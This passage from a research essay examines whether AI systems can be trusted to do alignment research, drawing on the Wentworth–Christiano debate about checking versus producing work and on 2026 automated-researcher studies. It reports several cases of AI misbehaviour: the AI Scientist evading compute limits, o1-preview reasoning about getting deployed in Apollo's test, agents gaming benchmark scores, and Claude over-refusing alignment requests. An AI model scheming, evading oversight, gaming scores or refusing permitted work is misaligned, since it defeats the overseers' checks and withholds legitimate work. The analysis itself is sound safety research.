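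This problem is worse at level 7, where the successor alters its own internals to evade inspection. People would need the delegate to run contained experiments on such systems and interpret the results. A delegate as capable as the systems it studies might evade inspection in the same way, and a much weaker one might not understand what they are doing. The plan could still succeed if a delegate of intermediate capability could avoid both problems, but nobody has shown that one could. At level 8 and above, a sudden leap in capability would make the weaker delegate's techniques useless for its successor, unless the delegate could contribute a theory that still held after the leap.

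The condition also affects which human research is worth doing now. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that improving an insufficient technique can do harm, because it may hide misalignment while making systems more capable. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard might therefore avoid working on human feedback or scalable oversight. Delegation is a reason to work on them anyway, since a technique that can't align the successor may still align the delegate. The sequel allows a similar exception when researchers have to master an easier technique before they can study a harder one. But a technique that only hid failures would be especially dangerous in the delegate, because the delegate does the safety research.

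### If only the cost falls

If delegation saves work but leaves the difficulty level unchanged, how much it saves depends on the part people still do themselves. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose an alignment project takes 100 units of human effort. Of these, 70 go to work that an AI system could do, such as writing code and running experiments, and 30 go to conceptual work, such as choosing the question, defining its terms and deciding what would count as an answer. If automation cuts the human effort on the delegable work by a factor of 20, from 70 units to 3.5, the whole project takes 33.5 units, about 90% of them conceptual.

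Suppose a better theory halves the conceptual part, perhaps because someone has found a definition of deception that settles many smaller questions at once. The table shows how much this would save with and without automation.

| Effect of AI | Total human effort | Conceptual share | Saved by halving the conceptual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% | 15% |
| Delegable part 20 times cheaper | 33.5 | 90% | 45% |
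| Conceptual part also 2 times cheaper | 18.5 | 81% | 41% |
| Conceptual part 5 times cheaper instead | 9.5 | 63% | 32% |

The better theory saves 15 units in each of the first two rows, but the saving matters more after automation because so little other work remains. Before automation, it lets the same researchers complete about 1.2 times as many projects, and afterwards about 1.8 times as many. The advantage is smaller if AI also helps with the conceptual work, as the last two rows show. In general, conceptual work becomes a larger share of the total whenever AI speeds it up less than the rest.

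The model is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when part of it can't be made faster. In *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, McAleese applied the law to ask what it would take for an automated researcher to do 1,000 years of work in one week. That would be a speed-up of about 52,000, and any work left to people would have to fit into the same week. If people kept 30% of the work, even an infinitely fast automated researcher would make the whole project only 3.3 times faster.

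How large the conceptual part really is remains a matter of judgement. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note on research strategy, divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

- carrying out a task that someone has already specified, such as running a benchmark on a new model
- open-ended technical work within a field, such as designing a new test for flattery
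- formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question
- strategic judgement about which questions matter

Africa expected AI to automate the first kind almost completely within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalisation over 18 months, mainly by suggesting ideas for them to assess. This is the third row of the table. For example, a model might propose 20 definitions of deceptive alignment, but a person would still have to decide which one captured the danger. Africa concluded that good research direction becomes more valuable as execution takes less work, and that funders should stop paying mainly for people to implement experiments.

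The evidence for this is limited. Researchers on three of the five agendas he considered said they had not yet found the right precise questions, which supports his claim that formalisation is the bottleneck, but five agendas are a small sample. He said there was little quantitative evidence about AI's ability to formalise problems and knew of no good benchmark for it. His other forecasts may also soon be out of date. He expected well-specified theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind machine-learning experiments, but also reported that the best score on a set of research-level mathematics problems had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. Faster progress on proofs would let people delegate part of conceptual theory too, leaving them to choose what to prove.

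The division between the two parts isn't fixed either. Africa reports that in machine learning, researchers can partly replace intuition with brute force, for example by running many cheap experiments on weak models. If this works for alignment, a laboratory could delegate some of the 30 conceptual units. But a laboratory that runs 20 times as many experiments has many more results to interpret, which could increase the conceptual part.

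### If people still have to provide the assurance

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post by Irving, Korbak and Hilton, gives a reason to doubt that the human part will shrink so much. It compares ways of automating the search for a method that produces safe and capable AI. In the least automated, such as scalable oversight, people write the overall method and AI systems fill in the details. People are confident that nothing the AI systems add can make the method unsafe. In a more automated one, AI systems do the research that produces the method, and people accept it because it performs well in tests.

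An AI system that searches for methods with good test results may find one that exploits a weakness in the tests. To trust the result, people need an argument that the tests still measure safety after such a search. They could limit how hard the system can search, but then they need to understand why the limit is strict enough. Irving, Korbak and Hilton conclude that assuring the safety of a method found this way takes similar work to assuring one that people wrote themselves, so for equal confidence the more automated approach "collapses" into the less automated one. They don't think this is necessarily bad, since automation could still make progress much faster.

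A commenter on *Automation collapse* calls the claim vague and restates it more cautiously. If someone has a good argument that they will recognise a correct result from an automated system, they may be able to find a more constrained system, with more of its structure defined by people, to which the same argument applies. The commenter thinks such a system is worth looking for, though finding one may not always be possible. Nobody yet has a well-developed argument that they would recognise a correct result, so it is hard to test whether less automation would work as well.

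Even this cautious form of the argument exposes a gap in Martin's example. A delegate at level 4 may be able to build interpretability tools for level 6, but people then have to decide whether those tools detect scheming. To design a good test, they need their own account of what makes a thought deceptive. The delegate has therefore lowered the difficulty level of building the tools, but not of verifying them.

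People could avoid this by trusting the delegate's judgement about the tools. *Automation collapse* is about research that people validate by testing, so its argument doesn't directly apply to this case. But gathering evidence to justify that trust is assurance work too. That work would be worthwhile if one well-understood delegate could produce many results that people would otherwise have to check separately.

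Africa identifies a related disagreement about how much of this assurance needs human judgement. Carlsmith thinks that people could verify a case for safety reasonably well by combining independent lines of evidence. Most of the work would then be collecting and weighing ordinary results, and AI could do a lot of it. Others suspect that this works only if aligning superintelligence never requires an argument too difficult for people to follow. If it does, even large amounts of simpler evidence can't replace strategic judgement.

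The effort model can include assurance. Suppose 20 of the 70 delegable units were really spent establishing that the experiments measured the right thing, and people have to keep doing this work themselves. The project then takes 52.5 units instead of 33.5, and automation makes it 1.9 times faster instead of 3 times. Conceptual work and assurance together make up about 95% of the remaining effort.

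The most serious omission is undetected error, which could make a project worse than useless. The model counts the effort that goes into a project and assumes that the answer is right, so a delegate that made every project three times faster but some of the answers wrong would look like a success. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers could come to believe that a badly misaligned system was safe even if none of their AI agents was scheming. The model also ignores the cost of computing power and the time people spend waiting for results, but those omissions only make the savings less certain.

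### Evidence from existing systems

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results if people describe the task and supervise. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using models to interpret other models' internals and monitor their reasoning before coding agents became popular in late 2025. Anthropic has also built agents that design tests and conduct open-ended investigations of new models, though with many limitations. Researchers including Geoffrey Irving have described four levels of automation, and Transformer places all of this work at the first.

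This work doesn't depend much on the alignment of the AI doing it, because people choose the task and can inspect the code and the results. Under these conditions, a model with mediocre alignment could be useful as long as its failures were visible.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a visible failure by the AI Scientist, a system built to complete research projects by itself. It tried to get around limits on its computing time and to download software libraries without permission, because its objective rewarded finished research regardless of the resources used. The sequel places this failure at levels 1 to 3, since the system didn't hide what it was doing and its developers caught it. Better instructions and feedback might have prevented it.

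The sequel's evidence for harder levels comes from a test of OpenAI's o1-preview by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The testers told the model to pursue a goal above all else and gave it a scenario about urban development. The model reasoned that it should choose the strategy that would get it deployed, then pursue its original goal. This resembles a failure at level 4 or higher. But the testers had supplied the goal and left out many of the safeguards a developer would normally use, so although the result shows that the model could reason this way, it is little evidence of how often the model would do so by itself. Martin described the AI Scientist, in contrast, as a genuine alignment failure, though a much simpler one.

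Both cases date from 2024, and AI systems have since become much more capable and taken on more research. Even a good record with later models would leave the main uncertainty, which is how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argued in 2025 that the difficulty could well be at the Apollo mark on Olah's line, and that researchers had seen little evidence to rule this out. He was somewhat sceptical that it would reach the P vs. NP mark, but thought it might come close.

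A delegate also has to accept the work. According to Africa, internal evidence at the UK AI Security Institute indicated that Claude, Anthropic's model, refused too many requests for alignment research. He saw this as a sign of blind spots that researchers might miss if they only ran more experiments. Training a model to refuse less could make it more useful without making it more trustworthy, because it would still be doing tasks that people had specified and could check. A system that automated interpretability for level 6 would have to be reliable on tasks that people could neither specify nor check, and existing delegates provide little evidence about that kind of reliability.

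## The argument that a client who does not understand the problem cannot delegate it

People who can neither specify a task nor check the result may gain nothing by handing it to an AI system. John Wentworth thinks most plans to delegate alignment research have this problem, and that the weak point is the people rather than the AI. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client still concludes that it is possible in principle.

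Wentworth's argument has six steps:

1. Whoever delegates a piece of thinking must know what to ask for, including which requests make sense at all.
2. They must be able to tell an expert from someone who only sounds like one.
3. They must notice when the work has failed.
4. Someone who does not understand the problem will usually fail at all three.
5. Trial and error cannot repair this, because a person who sees no failure has nothing to correct.
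6. People understand very little about how to align systems much more intelligent than themselves.

He concludes that attempts to delegate this research will fail by default, and that human understanding is the main bottleneck. Making the AI system more expert or more honest does little to remove it.

For the second step he quotes Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, who wrote that a company whose managers have no taste can't fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, because the managers can't recognise one. Choosing which behaviour to prompt or train for in a language model is the equivalent of hiring. Raters who can't tell good reasoning about alignment from bad can't reliably reward the good kind.

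In Wentworth's main example, a user asks an early language model, trained only to predict text, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever would probably follow that question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools looks inside the model and confirms that it is only predicting text. Their boss is relieved that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer.

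The colleague's finding is correct, but nobody has noticed that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. A perfect lie detector would not have helped, because the model wasn't lying. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment to see this particular mistake, and expected real mistakes to be subtler. The example is dated, because developers now train models to answer questions. In a newer version, a model might sincerely repeat what most alignment researchers believe, and a laboratory might mistake this for an independent judgement.

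Better software might prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth tells a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed. The manufacturer solved this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever, but first somebody had to know which mistake pilots were making. The designer of an interface for delegating alignment research would likewise need to understand alignment, or work closely with someone who did.

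Partial understanding is still useful, and in Wentworth's view a client who knows a little more usually does a little better. If the boss in the example had thought about ways for alignment to fail other than deception, they would have been more likely to notice the error. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment to study it themselves, especially the parts that concern systems much smarter than people. On this view, human theory about those parts is the best preparation for delegation, because learning tricks that will stop working on such systems would not prepare people to judge the work that matters.

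### What people already delegate

One reply is that people successfully delegate thinking all the time. The head of Apple, for example, could not design an iPhone alone. A commenter suggested that President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a Moon landing without knowing anything about rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come back.

Wentworth answered that successful delegation usually has some other explanation. The client could have done the work, only needed to keep up appearances, or was buying a standard product. Experts also check one another's work. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. As an example of failed delegation, Wentworth described his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business and hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. The result was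 a mess.

Another commenter pointed out that people don't need to know programming to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle couldn't identify a competent developer in advance and couldn't afford to keep paying new ones until the app worked. AI would change this by making further attempts cheap. A client who can't recognise an expert could then keep trying until the product works, provided the client can tell when it does. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third step of the argument, whether people would notice failures in alignment research.

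If people can't reliably judge solutions to alignment, human researchers might seem no better off than AI systems, a point Leike had also made. Wentworth replied that people who work on a problem become better at judging solutions to it, while a client who delegates everything stays ignorant. In the 2022 LessWrong discussion of Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth gave another reason why human researchers are better off. People who write their own proposals know how they arrived at them, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system may think so differently from people that faking reasoning they can follow would be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

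### Whether checking is easier than finding

The belief that checking is easier than finding partly comes from the P vs. NP question, since most computer scientists expect that some problems with quickly checked solutions are much harder to solve. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that this does not apply to problems whose solutions are hard to check. For those problems, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

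Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, replied that a client doesn't have to accept whatever work is delivered. A client who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one, and one who gets a program too obscure to check can send it back. He thought everyday experience was the better guide to delegation, since reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

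Wentworth objected that reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He also argued that people wouldn't have to find the flaws themselves, because other AI systems could point them out. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out.

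Christiano asked for examples of flaws that people would struggle to confirm even then. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any was weak evidence that they were rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or for disputes that an actual attack on the program could settle. His suggestion seems the better approach, because it would show how quickly the difficulty grows without requiring anyone to find a flaw that nobody can recognise.

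But confirming flaws one at a time doesn't establish that none are left. If F(x) means that a system behaves dangerously in situation x, a critic can prove it unsafe with a single example:

there is an x such that F(x).

To call the system safe, people need the opposite claim about every situation:

for all x, not F(x).

If a critic finds no problems, that supports the second claim only to the extent that the critic would have found a problem if there were one. To judge that, people need some idea of which problems are possible.

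Leike distinguished two versions of the premise in the same LessWrong discussion. In the strong version, people can judge alignment proposals unaided, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting many good proposals would be acceptable, since an AI system can always write more. If this were true, human feedback would be enough to align the first automated researcher, but he thought this version was probably false. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker version.

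Another participant illustrated the danger with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts are alignment proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ texts are correct proposals. A promising text picked at random then has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the most impressive one wouldn't help. Wentworth made a similar argument without numbers. Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to proposals by people, and that its conclusion doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill. Neither people nor AI systems pick texts at random, so the counts can't predict how often delegation would fail. But they do show that looking promising is not enough, and that the process behind a proposal matters.

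According to Christiano, deceiving a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but good work quickly becomes easier as the review gets longer and well-informed critics can point out flaws. How quickly depends on the field, and he put alignment somewhere in the middle, with mathematics at the easy end. Wentworth thought the fields differed because checking is easy where people already have precise, robust concepts, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano replied that people can recognise such concepts more easily than they can invent them.

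Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, questioned how to count the effort of designing something and the effort of checking it. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. If learning how to check counts as part of checking, then checking may take more effort than designing. But cryptographers can reuse what they learned on every later cipher, so this is mainly a reason to do the learning before the ciphers, or the AI proposals, start to arrive in large numbers.

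### "Easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tried to trace his whole disagreement with Christiano to one belief. His best guess was that Christiano thinks work is generally easy to check, so delegation usually works. Wentworth thinks most things in his own house have avoidable flaws that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. A chair, for example, may be comfortable in the shop but hurt the owner's neck months later. He expects delegated alignment research to be bad in the same way. He saw almost no chance that Christiano was right about checking, but still a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work.

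Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's, answered that this misrepresented Christiano, who doesn't think checking is generally easy and considers it hard to tell whether a job applicant will be good at the work. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim had always been that it is *easier* than producing. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample to that claim only if building a better one from scratch would take less effort than noticing the faults.

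This corrects Wentworth's account of his opponents but doesn't fully answer him. He replied that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check for it. His candidates were whether a system deceives strategically, whether it builds its own AI successor, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as ours do. An AI system that is safe in every respect but one may still be fatal, whereas a buyer only needs a chair to be good on balance.

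Xu saw strategic deception as many behaviours, some of which people can detect. If developers find simple forms of it, they learn that their training method tends to produce deception, and can stop, study it or change the method. He didn't expect this to be enough for a developer determined to build powerful AI whatever it found. Such a developer would need the chance that some form remains undetected to be small, and he thought people understood too little to make it so.

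Shah's own case for delegation hardly relies on the premise about checking. Suppose people have built AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must next align systems four times as smart. If they failed to align the first systems, further research by people alone probably won't save them. If they succeeded, those systems can help. The argument assumes that nobody can slow AI progress and that capabilities increase without a sudden leap. It also omits the possibility that the first systems have no hostile plan but produce poor research that looks good, which could mislead people who would otherwise have been more cautious.

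Christiano didn't reply under the post. A commenter explained that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since taking a job in the US government. Wentworth's position has changed little. In *The Plan* (2025), his annual statement of research strategy, he accepts that people will have to delegate some work if advanced AI arrives soon. He still expects human understanding to be the main limit, partly because people need it to tell real progress from "slop", work that only looks like progress. He plans to keep working on theory until very late.

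Wentworth's theory is about natural abstraction, the idea that some concepts are useful to any mind because of how the world works. The temperature of a gas is an example, because collisions between the molecules soon destroy almost all the other information that could help anyone predict what the gas will do. If AI systems use such concepts, interpretability researchers could use a theory of them to work out what to look for. One commenter doubted that the results so far amounted to much progress and thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples. If so, Wentworth could still be right that clients must understand a problem before they can delegate it, even if his own research is a poor way to gain that understanding.

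In a review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, accepted that ignorant clients misunderstand experts and trust bad ones without finding out. But she thought Wentworth had neglected his opponents' main source of hope, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If it weren't, she argued, public debate would be useless and nobody who solved alignment could convince anyone else.

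Kosoy considered training an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible. This might solve the problem of misunderstanding, but people who know little about alignment couldn't tell whether the training still worked for explanations about alignment. A reckless laboratory might also ask its AI system for advice and then follow a reckless plan. Kosoy thought delegation could still bring some benefit if people moved one step at a time, reflected for a long time on each proposal, and had strong protection against deception. But nobody yet knows how to build that protection, she said, and a laboratory racing its competitors may not have time for such long reflection.

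### A proof, a benchmark and a definition

How well each argument holds depends on the task. Mathematical proofs support Christiano's argument best, since finding one can take years, while a competent reader, or a computer if the proof is in a formal language, can check each step. Wentworth's objection applies to what the proof assumes. He imagines an AI system that gives him a proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. Every step might be valid, but he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the proof describes them correctly. Someone given a proof that a system is safe would likewise have to know whether the proof defines "safe" correctly.

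A new training method with a benchmark is a mixed case. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth asks how someone who pays a contractor for part of an app would find out whether the code has security holes. Both are right, because checking that a program works is a different task from checking that it is secure. A benchmark score is also easy to check. An AI agent could raise the score a hundred times in a week, and people could confirm every improvement without learning whether the benchmark measured honesty or, like some earlier ones, mostly accuracy.

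People have no comparable score for a definition of deception. Christiano's point about flaws still helps, because people can often recognise a counterexample they would not have thought of. Once someone mentions the stick insect, it is obvious that causing a false belief isn't enough for strategic deception. An AI system could supply hundreds of such cases and eliminate many bad definitions. But counterexamples could not settle whether sincere role-play should count as lying, because people disagree about whether it is a counterexample. To decide that, the client has to know what the definition is for, as Wentworth says. The client would also have to notice if every proposed definition left out the same kind of deception.

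### Where the argument applies on the scale

The earlier condition for a useful delegate, A(r) ≤ h < A(s), meant that the techniques people have mastered, up to level h, can align the delegate but not its successor. Wentworth's argument adds a requirement. Let v be the highest level at which people can tell good alignment work from bad by examining it, with whatever AI assistance they can trust. If they have to judge the delegate's work this way, they need

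A(r) ≤ h < A(s) ≤ v.

If v were equal to h, no successor could meet this condition, and people could delegate only research they could have done themselves. Wentworth thinks alignment is close to this situation. If checking is easier than producing, v is higher than h, but it may still be too low. For example, people who have mastered level 4 and can judge work at level 5 still can't judge a delegate's work on a successor at level 6. Kosoy's strategy amounts to choosing successors only slightly beyond h and learning from each, so that both h and v rise. People wouldn't need A(s) ≤ v if they had enough evidence about the delegate itself to trust work they couldn't judge, but they would need to understand that evidence.

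The argument is weak at levels 1 to 3 because failures show up in a system's behaviour. A client who understands alignment poorly can still reject bad work and try again.

Christiano's reply is most useful at levels 4 and 5, because AI critics can point out errors that people would miss on their own but can confirm once shown. Human theory makes this more likely to work by telling people which errors to ask about. People other than theorists may also be able to give such guidance, and experiments with AI researchers have begun to test how much of it those researchers need.

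The balance changes at level 6. Scheming is the kind of property Wentworth had in mind, since people need to rule it out in every situation and the system has a reason to hide it. The failures people catch may be only the obvious ones. Xu's proposal to learn from simple forms of deception is still promising, and contained experiments at level 7 would do this systematically. But people need a theory of how simple deception relates to hidden deception before they can use what they learn from one to draw conclusions about the other.

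At level 8, people have to judge the delegate's theory by argument, or by formal proof where they can state the right theorem. Wentworth's advice to study the hard parts early matters most here, but it is also hardest to follow. He expects people to gain only a limited understanding of how to align systems much smarter than themselves, because they have no such systems to test and will probably get them too late.

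## What AI researchers achieved on alignment tasks in 2026

Several studies published in 2026 tested parts of the plan to delegate alignment research to AI. Two of them, from Anthropic, used automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves. In both studies, the AARs improved a numerical score more than human researchers did. In another study, led from Princeton University, agents worked on open-ended research questions, and the people who had posed the questions rejected the results.

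### Learning from a weaker teacher

To study how people could train AI systems whose work they can't fully judge, researchers use a small, weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human overseers, who would also make mistakes. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

The usual measure is "performance gap recovered" (PGR). As EleutherAI, an AI research group, explains, it compares the student with its weak teacher and with a ceiling, which is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers:

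PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model learns only from the teacher and is then right 70% of the time, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. If it copied all the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, its PGR would be 0.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to AI agents. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the human result would correspond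 to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' result to 79.4%.

Each agent had its own workspace, could run experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. It couldn't see the correct answers, but it could submit predictions to a server and receive a PGR score. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the examples, then trained the strong model on the half that fitted best.

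The comparison favours the agents in two ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions without limit, so some of their progress may have come from fitting the test. Their results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports those results for two methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

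Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected the gain was small partly because they had used only a crude way of getting the model to express its preferences. Anthropic's summary calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

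The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so the student could ignore its teacher. Ignoring the teacher would give a high PGR without showing how to learn from a weak supervisor. Methods that used such patterns also did well on a separate set of harder questions, so the usual check for overfitting did not catch them. The researchers disqualified these entries.

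They also tested whether the agents needed direction. In the main experiment, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Nine other agents that received none soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or started from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The vague directions seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing, but the study compared only one team with directions and one without.

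### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten failures that researchers can already measure:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with users against the evidence
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
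- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training
- obeying prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is processing

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published research that other agents had compiled. An agent would propose a training method in a short paper before seeing any results, then train a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The rules prohibited using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

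The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. If honesty rose from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, the method had closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would give 30%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero overall.

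According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. One of these methods addressed deception. The target model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia but would go along with a document that named Sydney. The agents' method trained it to give the same answer in both situations. It also paired false statements with true ones in otherwise identical text, so the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

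For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original ones. They also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the agents' methods as cheating, and none of these was among the methods the study reported.

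The training may have made the models less useful. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general abilities, but their tests could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if the training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because the tests used the same 200 prompts, but a real loss still seems likely.

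A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes more cautious claims. It drops "reliably" from the title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

### Human ideas as competition and as starting points

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 human researchers. These researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write a training method, which the team then implemented and scored. For all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

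These results exaggerate the difference in ability between the agents and the human researchers. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, and for three of the seven failures, none of those ideas both passed the test of general abilities and improved the safety score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and probably benefited from some luck. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed with the 20% that six human researchers closed, but the human figure is an average across their proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which had the same central idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

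Whether human ideas would have helped the agents matters more for a plan to delegate research. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

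The August result seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points did help. The August result deserves more weight because it comes from many more runs. The newer agents had a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them the variety that the earlier agents got from their instructions.

Every team read the survey, which also limits what the experiment can show about human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. In a separate test without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with the survey and 20.7% without it, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. The study suggests that one more human idea adds little once agents have read the existing research, but it doesn't suggest that they could have managed without that research.

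### Training a stronger model

In most of these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. To align a successor, an agent would have to train a model more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 to Sonnet's 156). Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together.

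In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

This was a good result for so little data, but Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score. Anthropic's full training also has to address failures the audit did not cover, such as political bias. The early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

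### Research questions without a score

The agents in these studies always knew which number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' original authors, who knew the questions very well, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

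One paper, which is relevant to alignment, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data encounters data unlike what it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

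The agents completed the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the team's colleagues had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent did produce one result of some interest. Narrow training on harmful answers, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave more broadly, but training only on the style of such answers did not.

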